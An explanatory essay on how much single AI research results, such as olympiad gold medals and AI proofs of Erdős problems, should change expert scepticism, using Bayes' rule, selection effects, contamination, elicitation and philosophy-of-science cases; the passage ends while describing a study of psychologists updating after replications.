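# Whether a single research result can reverse expert scepticism about AI, and how researchers change their minds on AI progress

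## What counts as changing an expert's mind about AI

Researchers disagree about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do and how fast they will improve. A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a certain kind of task. A sceptic is an expert who gives such a claim, or a forecast of fast progress, a low probability. Scepticism can be sensible or stubborn, depending on the evidence at the time.

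After a striking AI result, people regularly argue that the sceptics must now give way. In July 2025 experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best school students, which was enough for a gold-medal score. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, mathematicians who had dismissed AI models as too error-prone then began to try them. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the result impressive in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reposted, but also warned against reading too much into recent progress. Whether the olympiad result changed expert minds depends on what it was supposed to prove and on what counts as a changed mind.

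### Models, agents, benchmarks and formal proofs

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It can spend more computing time on a harder question, which often helps, so the same model may solve a problem that it failed when given less time. An agent is a model with software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a file system, and work through many steps towards a goal with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines these terms in much the same way.

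A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a recent one made up of 68 unsolved problems from the collection of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Every answer must be a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check each step. An ordinary proof leaves out many steps for a trained reader to fill in. People first write the conjecture in Lean and keep a trusted copy. When the AI system submits its proof, a checking program confirms that it proves exactly the trusted statement and adds no assumptions. The program then runs the whole proof again through Lean's core.

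People don't have to trust the author of a proof that passes Lean's check, but they still have to make sure that the Lean statement means what the original problem meant. For example, one Erdős problem mentions the "density" of a set, a word with several technical meanings. An AI agent settled the problem under two of them, and a third was still open when Adamczewski and Bloom wrote.

### Four claims behind one result

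People may take a single success as proof of any of these:

1. The system did something once.
2. The system does it reliably.
3. The ability extends to other tasks.
4. Progress will continue.

In an invented case, a company announces that its model has proved a conjecture that Vera Holm, a specialist in graph theory, posed fifteen years ago. Holm reads the proof, finds no mistake and accepts that the result is correct. Then she learns that the company tried 300 problems of this kind and solved four, so she does not believe that the model is reliable. She also rejects the claim that it can solve other kinds of problems, because the proof combines two counting methods she knows well, while the problems she cares about most have no known method of attack. Nor does she accept that progress will continue at this pace, because the company spent forty times as much on computing as it had the year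 before, and nobody can multiply spending by forty every year. Holm's position is consistent. She may be wrong about reliability, other problems or the future, but this proof is not enough to show that she is.

Researchers can measure the gap between doing a task once and doing it reliably. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt the same tasks several times. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Two agents that both average 50% can therefore be quite different to work with. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 1, while one that solves every task half the time scores 0. The researchers measured reliability by consistency and several other properties,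 and found that large gains in accuracy across 15 models released over 24 months came with only small gains in reliability.

How much unreliability matters depends on how easily the results can be checked. If its attempts are independent, a system that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100. With a proof checker to discard the failed attempts, that system is a useful mathematical tool. But an agent that deletes a company's database on 1% of its runs is of little use.

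The olympiad result is better evidence for reliability than for any new ability. In *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50. Two months earlier, Google's Deep Think model had already solved a problem rated 30. But Epoch AI was impressed that the models produced five complete proofs with a single submission each. It also concedes that the gold medals were more informative for people who had not followed the earlier results.

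Experts usually disagree most about whether an ability extends to other tasks. Litt was cautious in July 2025 because olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years and needs long-term planning. Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician known for work on black holes, makes a wider objection after much stronger results. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that many of the AI proofs of 2026 are correct. He denies that they justify the prediction by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman that AI will become superhuman at mathematics within a few years and will propose definitions and conjectures as well as proofs. Klainerman gives the example of Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves the equation of degree five, and Évariste Galois, who explained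 why with a theory that transformed algebra. On this view, AI has so far matched Abel but not Galois. This is a fair argument against inferring from proofs alone that AI will be able to build theories, but it gives no positive reason to think that it won't.

Many such disputes are partly about wording. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) writes the capability claim as a template, with blanks for which AI tools will do which research tasks, in which fields, at what cost, with how much human supervision and at what success rate. Two experts who disagree about whether "AI can do research mathematics" may agree on every fact but have filled in the blanks differently.

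On the fourth claim, that progress will continue, experts can draw very different forecasts from the same record. Early in 2026 Litt told Quanta Magazine that he would be shocked if AI tools were not, in many measurable ways, better than every human mathematician within 20 years. Igor Pak of the University of California, Los Angeles, expected certain great problems of number theory to stay open for centuries and doubted that AI could make any progress on them. Even when rapid progress follows an early result, that does not make the result good evidence that the progress would come. Litt had said in July 2025 that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was not clearly on the horizon. By October 2026 Klainerman listed the hypothesis among the famous problems on which breakthroughs had been announced in AI-generated work, but five olympiad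 solutions had still been weak grounds for predicting such announcements.

### Four signs of a changed mind

The most direct sign that an expert has changed their mind is a shift in their credence, the probability they give to a claim. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change it. However, credences are private, and most experts never put a number on theirs.

Another sign is a new forecast date, usually the year by which the expert thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Dates and credences can change separately. An expert who is 95% sure that AI will some day do original mathematics may move the forecast date from 2060 to 2035 after a new result and still be 95% sure that it will happen. Another expert may raise the probability of success by 2030 from 5% to 20% but keep the forecast date at 2050 because of remaining doubts about the later stages.

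A new way of working is easier to observe, but it mainly shows that a tool has become worth the trouble. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, told Quanta Magazine that some colleagues stop talking to a model once everything it says seems slightly wrong, while he puts up with the errors for the sake of the good ideas. Both groups may have the same opinion of the model's accuracy. Ernest Ryu, who works on optimisation theory, kept getting incorrect proofs from ChatGPT when he tried an open problem from 1983. He checked each attempt, kept the correct parts and fed them back, and after about 12 hours of work over three days he had a proof of a simplified version. Ryu needed no high opinion of the model's reliability to do this, only the ability to catch its mistakes. (He later took leave from his university to work at OpenAI, a much larger change of working life.)

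Public statements are the easiest sign to collect and probably the hardest to interpret. At the main American mathematics conference in January 2026, Quanta Magazine heard many nervous jokes about obsolescence, but everyone who spoke on the record insisted that AI would be a helper. The survey *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes a colleague who had always answered enthusiasm about AI with calm counter-examples. Shortly after OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers on 372 open problems in October 2026, the colleague said over lunch, "I think I have chosen a good time to retire." That sounds like a large change of mind, but it was published only because someone else wrote it down.

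An expert's statements about AI may also change because the systems have changed. In a December 2025 interview, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) records his report in August 2026 that leading models surpassed him on some tasks. Both statements may have been accurate when he made them. To show that he had changed his mind, rather than described newer models, one would need an earlier forecast from him of what models could do by August 2026.

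Experts also make statements for reasons other than reporting their beliefs. Tao observes that people sometimes confuse whether a capability claim is true with whether it is desirable. Klainerman calls Tsimerman's prediction irresponsible partly because it demoralises young mathematicians, which is an objection to announcing the prediction and has no bearing on whether it is true.

### Ordinary reasons for doubt

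An expert may have good reason not to change their mind after a result is announced. The most common reason is contamination: the test questions or their answers were already in the model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Most developers neither track nor disclose contamination, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With open problems, the model has no complete solution to copy. It can still combine results that were already in the literature, which may be legitimate research or a small adjustment of old work. Adamczewski and Bloom note that experts may need time to tell which.

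Selection means reporting successes without failures. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that early in 2026, while individual AI solutions to Erdős problems spread widely online, a database of attempts showed success rates of only one to two percent. Those rates are for older models, but the number of attempts matters for any announcement. Selection can also happen within a single problem, when a system writes many solutions and submits the one it grades highest. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compares this to students who work separately and then hand in the group's best answer. Some teams do report their failures. Tao and three colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and published all the results.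 It improved on the best known result for 23, equalled it for 36 and fell short on the rest.

Hidden human help is harder to detect from outside. A mathematician may choose the problem, suggest the method, reject bad attempts and repair the final text, and the announcement may mention none of it. In a post after the 2025 olympiad, Tao argued that AI capability is not a single quantity and can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and assistance a tool gets and how people report the results. Even full disclosure may not settle who deserves credit. Ravi Vakil of Stanford, whose team found a proof in conversation with a version of Google's Gemini, told Quanta Magazine that he could not say whether the central idea belonged to the team or to the model.

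The last of the usual reasons is that the announcer has a stake in the result. Companies that sell AI models make many of the largest announcements, and they gain from the attention. The president of the olympiad, Gregor Dolinar, said his organisation could not validate the methods behind the 2025 results, including the amount of computing used. Sceptics have interests too, since a mathematician may be defending the value of skills built over a lifetime.

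A formal proof means readers don't have to trust the announcer that a result is correct, but it doesn't answer questions about selection, help and cost. First Proof, a project by working mathematicians, answers more of these questions at once. In its second round, in 2026, contributors supplied ten research problems that they had solved but never posted online. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty referees judged the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

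Negative results need the same scrutiny. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models up to $300 and 72 hours for each of their problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the other four solved none. By comparison, OpenAI reportedly used as many as 10,000 agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The low scores show what the models can do with up to $300 per problem under those rules. They are weak evidence about the most that AI can do, because that depends on elicitation (the prompting, tools and computing time people use to get a model's best performance). The Lean requirement also lowers scores, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean.

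### Where the evidence on belief change comes from

Six kinds of evidence bear on how experts revise their views, and each has a characteristic weakness.

- Experiments control what people see and measure their beliefs before and after, which makes it possible to say what caused a change. The participants are often students, and the topic is seldom one on which they have staked a career.
- Panels put the same questions to the same experts over months or years. They tend to be small, and people who agree to keep answering may be unusually ready to revise.
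- Surveys reach whole fields. But each round may draw different respondents, so the average can move although no individual has changed their mind.
- Bets make error costly and fix the question in writing. Few experts make them, and a bet reveals little about credence: someone who accepts even odds against a claim shows only that they put it below 50%. Litt's lost bet on AI mathematics does not by itself date his change of view.
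- Historical records, such as papers and hiring decisions, show what experts did at the time. Nobody can rerun the history without the result in question, so cheaper computers or a new generation of researchers may explain the same shift.
- First-person accounts give reasons that no other source contains, but they depend on memory.

Memory of past beliefs is known to be unreliable. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked students early in a semester whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of them read a one-sided text on spanking, gave their current belief and tried to recall their first answer. Those whose text opposed their view were more likely to change it, and students tended to recall their earlier belief as closer to their new one than it had been. If experts do the same, a converted sceptic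 will remember being less sceptical than they were. Students with little invested in the topic are an imperfect guide to senior researchers, but the finding is reason enough to prefer a dated statement to a recollection.

People can also misjudge AI's present effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of experienced programmers who believed that AI was making them more productive when it was slowing them down by 19% on complex tasks.

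## What theory says one result can do to a belief

Suppose a sceptic thinks a claim about what AI can do has a 10% chance of being true, and then a company reports that its model has done the task. How much the sceptic should raise that estimate depends largely on how likely such a report was even if the claim were false. The sceptic can calculate the new estimate with Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

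The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A credence of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, which means that the person thinks it fair to stake $1 on the claim against someone else's $9. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two turns odds back into a credence, so odds of 3 to 1 give 3/4, or 75%.

Bayes' rule is then a multiplication:

odds after the result = likelihood ratio × odds before the result

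The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence therefore supports a claim by undermining its competitors, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. If the result is equally probable under the competing claims, the ratio is 1 and the result should not change anyone's belief in the claim.

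Suppose a sceptic starts with odds of 1:9 (a credence of 10%) that a company's claim is true. A success report has probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, because flawed tests can produce the same report, perhaps through contamination or hidden human help. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so the odds rise to 2:9 and the sceptic's credence to only 18%. Now suppose the testers use unseen problems, publish full logs and have the proof checked, and that this cuts the probability of a false success to 0.02. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.8/0.02 = 40, the odds 40:9 and the credence 82%. The model has performed no better, but other explanations for its success are now much less likely.

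The starting point matters too:

| Credence before | After the flawed test (ratio 2) | After the strict test (ratio 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 29% |
| 10% | 18% | 82% |
| 50% | 67% | 98% |

A sceptic who starts by giving a claim a 1% chance of being true can agree with a colleague about every detail of the strict test and still think the claim is probably false. The colleague can question why the sceptic started so low, but the remaining doubt does not by itself show that the sceptic refused to look at the evidence.

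The chance of a false success also limits how far any single report can move a belief. Moving a sceptic from 10% to 95% requires a likelihood ratio of 171, so even if a capable model were certain to pass, the chance of a false success would have to be below about 0.6%. Several weaker results can have the same effect because the ratios of independent results multiply, so five reports with a ratio of 2 give 32, and six give 64. But six reports from tests with the same contaminated questions aren't independent, and their combined weight is closer to that of one report than six.

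The usual complaint about Bayes' rule, and a fair one, is that nobody knows the inputs. Nobody has measured the 0.4 or the 0.02, and the chance of a false success has to cover explanations that no one has thought of yet, so people can choose numbers that protect their opinion. Strong evidence makes it harder to protect an opinion this way. Two experts who start at 5% and 50% and accept a likelihood ratio of 40 end at 68% and 98%, so both now think the claim is more likely true than not. If they still disagree sharply, they can find out whether they differ about the test or about what they believed before it.

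### One success out of many attempts

An impressive success can be almost worthless as evidence of reliability if it was selected from many attempts. If a system solves a certain kind of problem on 0.5% of attempts, the chance that 500 independent attempts all fail is 0.995^500, or about 8%. A company that makes 500 attempts therefore has about a 92% chance of at least one success to announce.

Suppose a company announces that its AI system succeeded at least once in 500 attempts. A system with a 0.5% success rate would have a 92% chance of doing this, and a system with a 5% success rate would be practically certain to. The announcement therefore favours the better system by a ratio of only 1/0.92, or about 1.1. But it is strong evidence that the task is possible at all. A system that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would have only a 0.5% chance of any success in 500, so the announcement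 favours the system with the 0.5% success rate over this one by a ratio of about 180. If the company had instead named one problem in advance and made one attempt, a success would have favoured the 5% system over the 0.5% system by a ratio of 10.

Physicists ran into this problem in the 1960s, when they looked for new particles by searching graphs for bumps above a smooth background. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, they informally accepted a bump of three standard deviations, which chance alone produces 0.27% of the time at any one place on a graph. Then someone pointed out that physicists were plotting so many graphs each year that chance would probably produce some bumps of that size. They raised the threshold to four standard deviations, which chance produces 0.0064% of the time.

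AI researchers can deal with selection more directly by fixing the list of problems beforehand and counting failures as well as successes. Adamczewski and Bloom did this with their Erdős problems, which let them estimate a cost of roughly $10,000 per solution. Their additional runs show how much one attempt depends on luck. Two of the conjectures were each solved in only one of three attempts, so a single attempt could easily have missed them.

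A published count of attempts doesn't always give a success rate, however. *From Solvers to Research* discusses a project that used AI to screen 700 Erdős conjectures labelled as open, after which human experts classed 13 as addressed. The AI system had produced apparently new solutions to five of these and found existing solutions in the literature for the other eight. No one had independently confirmed that all 700 were open either, so 13 out of 700 is a poor estimate of how often the system can solve an open problem.

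### Saying in advance what would convince you

Before seeing a result, a person can work out where each possible outcome would leave them. The average of those future credences, weighted by how likely the person thinks each outcome is, must equal their present credence. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives this in a few lines. If H is the claim and E the result, then

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

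In the strict test, a sceptic who starts at 10% should expect a success report with probability 9.8%, which is 0.1 × 0.8 plus 0.9 × 0.02. A success would raise the credence to 82%, and a failure would lower it to 2.2%. The average of these two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly the original 10%. An optimist who starts at 90% would rise to 99.7% after a success and fall to 65% after a failure, so a failure would change the optimist's credence much more than a success would.

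So nobody can count both outcomes of a test in their own favour. Yudkowsky's example is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. An accused woman's fear was taken as proof of guilt, but so was her calm, because witches were said to put on a bold front. A sceptic who attributes every AI success to contamination and every failure to inability is making the same mistake. So is an optimist who takes every success as proof of ability and blames every failure on bad prompting.

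The rule also limits when someone can consistently say "this result would convince me". Suppose a sceptic at 10% says that an AI proof of a certain conjecture would take them to 90%. They cannot consistently think such a proof more than about 11% likely, because 0.11 × 90% is already about 10%. If they also say that the proof has a 40% chance of appearing within two years, their credence should already be at least 36% (0.4 × 90%). Asking for both numbers is a good way to test whether a question is a real crux (one whose answer would change the person's mind). In general, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold (Carlsmith 2023, *Predictable updating about AI risk*).

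A person can sometimes still predict the direction of their next change of mind. Someone who is 50% confident in a claim might see an 80% chance of mildly encouraging news that takes them to 60%, and a 20% chance of a disappointment that takes them to 10%. They will probably move up, but the average weighted by probability is still 50%. So a long run of small increases does not prove that an expert has been irrational. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* objects to critics who see such a run and tell the person to move at once to where it seems to be heading.

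The rule describes an ideal reasoner who has already considered every possibility, which no researcher has done. People also change their minds when they hear a new argument, and they cannot average over arguments they have not heard. Carlsmith accepts that consistency with one's past views is the wrong goal. Someone who said 0.1% last year and believes 10% now should admit the mistake. But the rule still reveals contradictions between things a person says on the same day, as with the sceptic who expects the proof but doubts the claim.

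### Which assumption to give up

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that real experiments never test one claim at a time. To get a prediction from a theory, a scientist also needs auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work and that nothing else is disturbing the measurement. When the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but Duhem wrote of the experiment that "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (quoted in Mayo, 1996, *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*). The American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to a person's whole body of beliefs, and philosophers now call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

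AI tests rely on many auxiliary assumptions. *h1* (2026), a paper about an automated theorem prover, reports 16 runs on one Erdős problem that all ended in timeout errors from the software that runs Lean. The researchers counted these runs as failures, but a score of 0 out of 16 could mean that the system could not prove the statement, that it wrote code that was too slow to check, or that the time limit was too short.

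The philosopher Jon Dorling argued that scientists can use Bayes' rule to decide which proposition to doubt. His main example concerns the moon, whose motion appeared to be speeding up very slowly. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this, and astronomers considered it a triumph for the theory. In the nineteenth century John Couch Adams found a mistake in the calculation, and the theory no longer matched the observations. Astronomers treated the mismatch as a minor embarrassment and kept the theory, giving up the auxiliary assumption that influences such as tidal friction were too small to matter. This looks dogmatic, because they had given the same observation a lot of weight when it seemed to support Newton.

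Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, defends the astronomers with a probability calculation. It starts with a 90% probability for Newton's theory and 60% for the auxiliary assumption, and treats the two as independent.

- If both are true, the observation cannot occur.
- If the auxiliary assumption is false, some unknown influence is at work. Whether or not Newton is right, it has a 1 in 20 chance of producing an effect of the observed size.
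- If Newton is wrong and the auxiliary assumption is true, a rival theory has to explain the observation. Dorling gives only 1 in 50 of the rivals (by probability) any chance of this, and even those have to get the size right, which is again 1 in 20.

The observation then has probability 0.4 × 1/20 = 0.0200 if Newton is right, and 0.0200 + (0.6 × 1/50 × 1/20) = 0.0206 if Newton is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.97, so the probability of Newton's theory falls from 90% to 89.7%, while the probability of the auxiliary assumption falls from 60% to 0.3%.

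One might think that Newton's theory survives because it started with the higher credence. Dorling found that this matters surprisingly little:

| Newton before | Auxiliary before | Newton after | Auxiliary after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 89.7% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 99% | 75% | 16.5% |
| 60% | 90% | 56% | 6.7% |

Newton's theory loses little credibility because almost none of its rivals could explain the observation either. If the main rival had predicted it outright, Dorling's formula would lower the probability of Newton's theory from 90% to 78% and that of the auxiliary assumption from 60% to 13%. Dorling adds that rivals of this kind are common in the social sciences. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall, but they rose, as most other theories had predicted, so the result should have lowered confidence in Marx's theory.

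Dorling also describes results that are too good to be true. Believers in extrasensory perception say that it is delicate and works only under ideal conditions. If a subject in a well-run laboratory guessed a thousand cards without one mistake, Dorling thinks an impartial judge would suspect cheating and lose some faith in the phenomenon. A perfect score on an old public benchmark similarly raises suspicion of contamination, but this usually discredits the score and leaves belief in the claimed capability largely unchanged.

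Mayo objects that Dorling has only described the astronomers' verdict in the language of probability. If the numbers he gave Newton's theory and the auxiliary assumption were swapped, the same calculation would condemn Newton's theory. Someone would have to justify the numbers to decide which verdict is right. Mayo would rather have scientists test the auxiliary assumption by itself. Until it has passed a severe test, the failed prediction neither justifies blaming the theory nor proves the assumption false. On this view, Dorling was far too confident in his 0.3% figure, since the astronomers had not yet shown that tidal friction was responsible.

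Dorling answers worries about his figures by saying that his conclusion holds even if the numbers change a lot, as the table shows. But it does depend on the 1 in 50, which is his estimate of what nineteenth-century scientists thought of theories they had mostly never worked out. Mayo's advice is more useful in an ongoing dispute about AI, because people can check whether a test was fair. Dorling's calculation helps them see how much such a check matters.

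### Turning points that appear later

Duhem's problem suggests that a determined scientist need never abandon a belief because of a single result. The Hungarian philosopher Imre Lakatos built on this idea, arguing that scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of central claims that they protect by adjusting auxiliary assumptions. A programme is progressive while these adjustments lead to new predictions that come true, and degenerating when they only explain away failures.

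Lakatos concluded that experiments are crucial only in hindsight. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, but for decades they had no better theory and treated this as one unsolved puzzle among many. The discrepancy became a famous refutation of Newton after Einstein's general relativity explained it in 1915.

Sceptics about AI can apply Lakatos's standard to their own views. Suppose a sceptic says that models only recombine known methods. If the sceptic names a class of problems on which models should keep failing, and they do fail there, the view is progressive. If the sceptic adds a new qualification after each success, it is degenerating. An optimist's view is also degenerating if they explain every missed forecast by a temporary obstacle.

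Lakatos never said how long a scientist may stay with a degenerating programme, and programmes do sometimes recover. Mayo notes that he also conceded that a scientist could defend any hard core "progressively". He held that people may stick with a failing programme as long as they keep an honest public record of its failures, while journals and funders are free to stop supporting it. This sets no deadline for a sceptic to change their mind, which is probably right, but it makes a written record of predictions valuable to both sides.

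Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) goes further. Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, model solutions and standards, and treat failures as puzzles to solve later. When enough serious puzzles pile up, the field enters a crisis, and some of its members move to a new paradigm with partly different standards. Since the two camps disagree about what counts as a good problem or a good answer, no single result can force everyone across. (Kuhn quoted the physicist Max Planck's gloomy remark that a new truth wins when its opponents die.)

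Klainerman's comparison of Abel and Galois partly fits Kuhn's picture. A mathematician who thinks building theories is central to mathematics may be impressed by another hard proof from an AI system and still not consider it the kind of achievement that matters. Kuhn's picture fits less well where experts share standards, as most mathematicians do when judging whether a proof is correct.

Lakatos accused Kuhn of reducing scientific change to mob psychology. Kuhn answered that scientists on both sides of a dispute care about accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but may reasonably weigh them differently. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, tried to reconcile Kuhn's account with Bayesianism by using experienced scientists' judgements of which ideas are plausible as the starting credences in Bayes' rule. Two such scientists can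 then start with very different credences and still have to update them on the same evidence.

Physicists working on the same experiment can be persuaded by different kinds of evidence. When a team using the Gargamelle detector reported the weak neutral current, a new kind of particle interaction, several members cared most about a single photograph of a neutrino striking an electron. Others were persuaded by the spread of many events through the detector. The historian Peter Galison, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, links this to two traditions, one that prizes the single "golden event" and one that relies on statistics. Kent Staley replied that the golden event is also a statistical argument, convincing because the background could hardly have produced it. In Bayes' terms, the denominator of the likelihood ratio is tiny. A single AI proof can be a golden event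 for the claim that a system did something once, but showing that the system is reliable requires counting how often it succeeds.

### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that checking whether an experiment was done well can be circular. Scientists trust a result if the apparatus is good. But when they are looking for something nobody has detected before, they may judge the apparatus by whether it gives the right result, and they disagree about what the right result is. Collins called this the experimenters' regress.

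Collins's main case is Joseph Weber's search for gravitational waves. Weber hung up large aluminium bars and measured their vibrations, and in 1969 he claimed to have detected about seven peaks a day. Other physicists thought this far too many, because a universe that gave off so much radiation would soon burn itself up. Six other experiments found nothing. Yet Feiten recounts in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that Weber criticised all six, and that his own critics found fault with five. The scientists Collins interviewed cited the size of the laboratory, the experimenter's personality and even nationality among their reasons for trusting or distrusting an experiment. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could settle the matter.

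The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin disagrees. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that Weber's critics exchanged data and computer programs, and found no signal when they analysed their own data by Weber's preferred method. Their detectors also picked up test pulses of known energy, which Weber's apparatus failed to do. Weber had admitted a programming error and had reported coincidences between two detectors whose data were taken four hours apart. Franklin accepts that no formal rule settled the dispute, but thinks the physicists made a reasoned judgement.

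Collins replies that he never argued that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. He makes the narrower point that the pulses are a fair check only if they affect the bar in the same way as a gravitational wave, and that Weber could have held out longer by denying that they do. But Feiten finds a gap in Collins's argument, which is that scientists may mention nationality and prestige even when better criteria exist. A later analysis, *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022), draws on both sides and treats the dispute as both social and evidential. That seems the fairest reading, because the experiments left some room for argument, but by the end Weber had many more problems to explain away than his critics did.

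### A weak model or weak prompting

A very similar regress arises when an AI model fails a test. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have chosen poor prompts, withheld useful tools or stopped too early. Knowing what the model can do would help the testers judge whether their elicitation was good enough, but the test was meant to establish what the model can do.

Dorling's method shows how two people can draw different lessons from one failure. Suppose an optimist is 90% confident that a model has an ability, a sceptic is 10% confident, and both are 60% confident that the elicitation was good enough. For simplicity, assume that a capable model passes when the elicitation is good and fails when it is bad, and that an incapable model always fails. If the model fails, the optimist's confidence in the ability drops only to 78%, but their confidence in the elicitation drops to 13%.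 The sceptic's confidence drops to 4% in the ability and 57% in the elicitation. Both have followed Bayes' rule, though each may think the other is making excuses.

They would agree much more if they had better reason to trust the test. If they were 95% confident in the elicitation beforehand, the same failure would lower the optimist's belief from 90% to 31%.

Poor elicitation can lower a model's score, and the size of the effect seems to vary by benchmark. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger budgets than usual, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes), and let them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. The gain was the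 same size on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. The gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, a much larger budget added only 0.3 points.

Older models tended to stop improving on FrontierMath at smaller budgets, while newer ones usually kept improving as the budget grew. A test with a fixed budget can therefore understate new models more than old ones, and a sceptic who relies on it may miss some of the progress. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as within a model's reach only if it solved the task in at least two of five independent attempts, which reduces the risk of overstating its ability because of one lucky success.

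The wording of a test can also make a model seem less capable than it is. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) discusses two ways to test a model's grasp of grammar. Testers can ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one. Answering the question also requires the ability to talk about grammar, so a model may fail it and still have the knowledge the testers wanted to measure.

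Published papers often give readers too little information to judge the results. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. The typical paper used a model well behind the best one available at the time of testing, although the gap was only about a third as large among papers that stated their test dates. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models said whether reasoning was switched on, yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. *Frontier Lag* does not show that better models would have passed, so its findings are a reason to give reported failures less weight, but not to treat them as successes.

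An optimist could keep blaming a model's failures on the prompting indefinitely. Testers can partly guard against this by calibrating, as Weber's critics did. They can include problems that the model has already solved under good conditions, and if it fails those too, the set-up is probably broken. (Collins's worry applies here, since easy problems may not show whether the set-up is good enough for hard ones.) Testers can also raise the budget in steps. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not found the model's limit. If the score levels off early, as on HealthBench, the excuse that the model needed more time becomes much weaker, though McFadyen and colleagues caution that different tools or prompts might still help. An optimist who still blames the prompting should be able to name a change that would make the model succeed, and say before anyone tries it how far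 their credence will fall if it makes no difference.

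## Experiments on how experts revise their beliefs

Bayes' rule specifies how far a result should move a belief. To measure how far experts actually move, researchers have to record the experts' beliefs before the evidence arrives, because people remember their old opinions badly. Psychologists have done this carefully with other psychologists. One researcher surveyed AI experts before and after they read a short text about AI risks, and a research group asked programmers how much AI tools had sped them up and also measured their actual speed.

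### Psychologists and replication results

McDiarmid and colleagues questioned psychologists about a set of findings before multi-lab replications of those findings were complete, and again once the results were known. In a multi-lab replication, many laboratories repeat an earlier study, using the same procedure, to see whether its finding holds up. They pool their data, so the combined result is usually much more precise than the original.

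McDiarmid's thesis, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), reports a sample of 1,096 psychologists. They read summaries of the original findings and estimated the size of each effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. They also estimated the probability that the effect was larger than *d* = 0.1, the threshold for a non-trivial effect. (At 0.1, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group only about 53% of the time.) The researchers then compared the psychologists' revised answers with those of a Bayesian model given the same initial beliefs and data.

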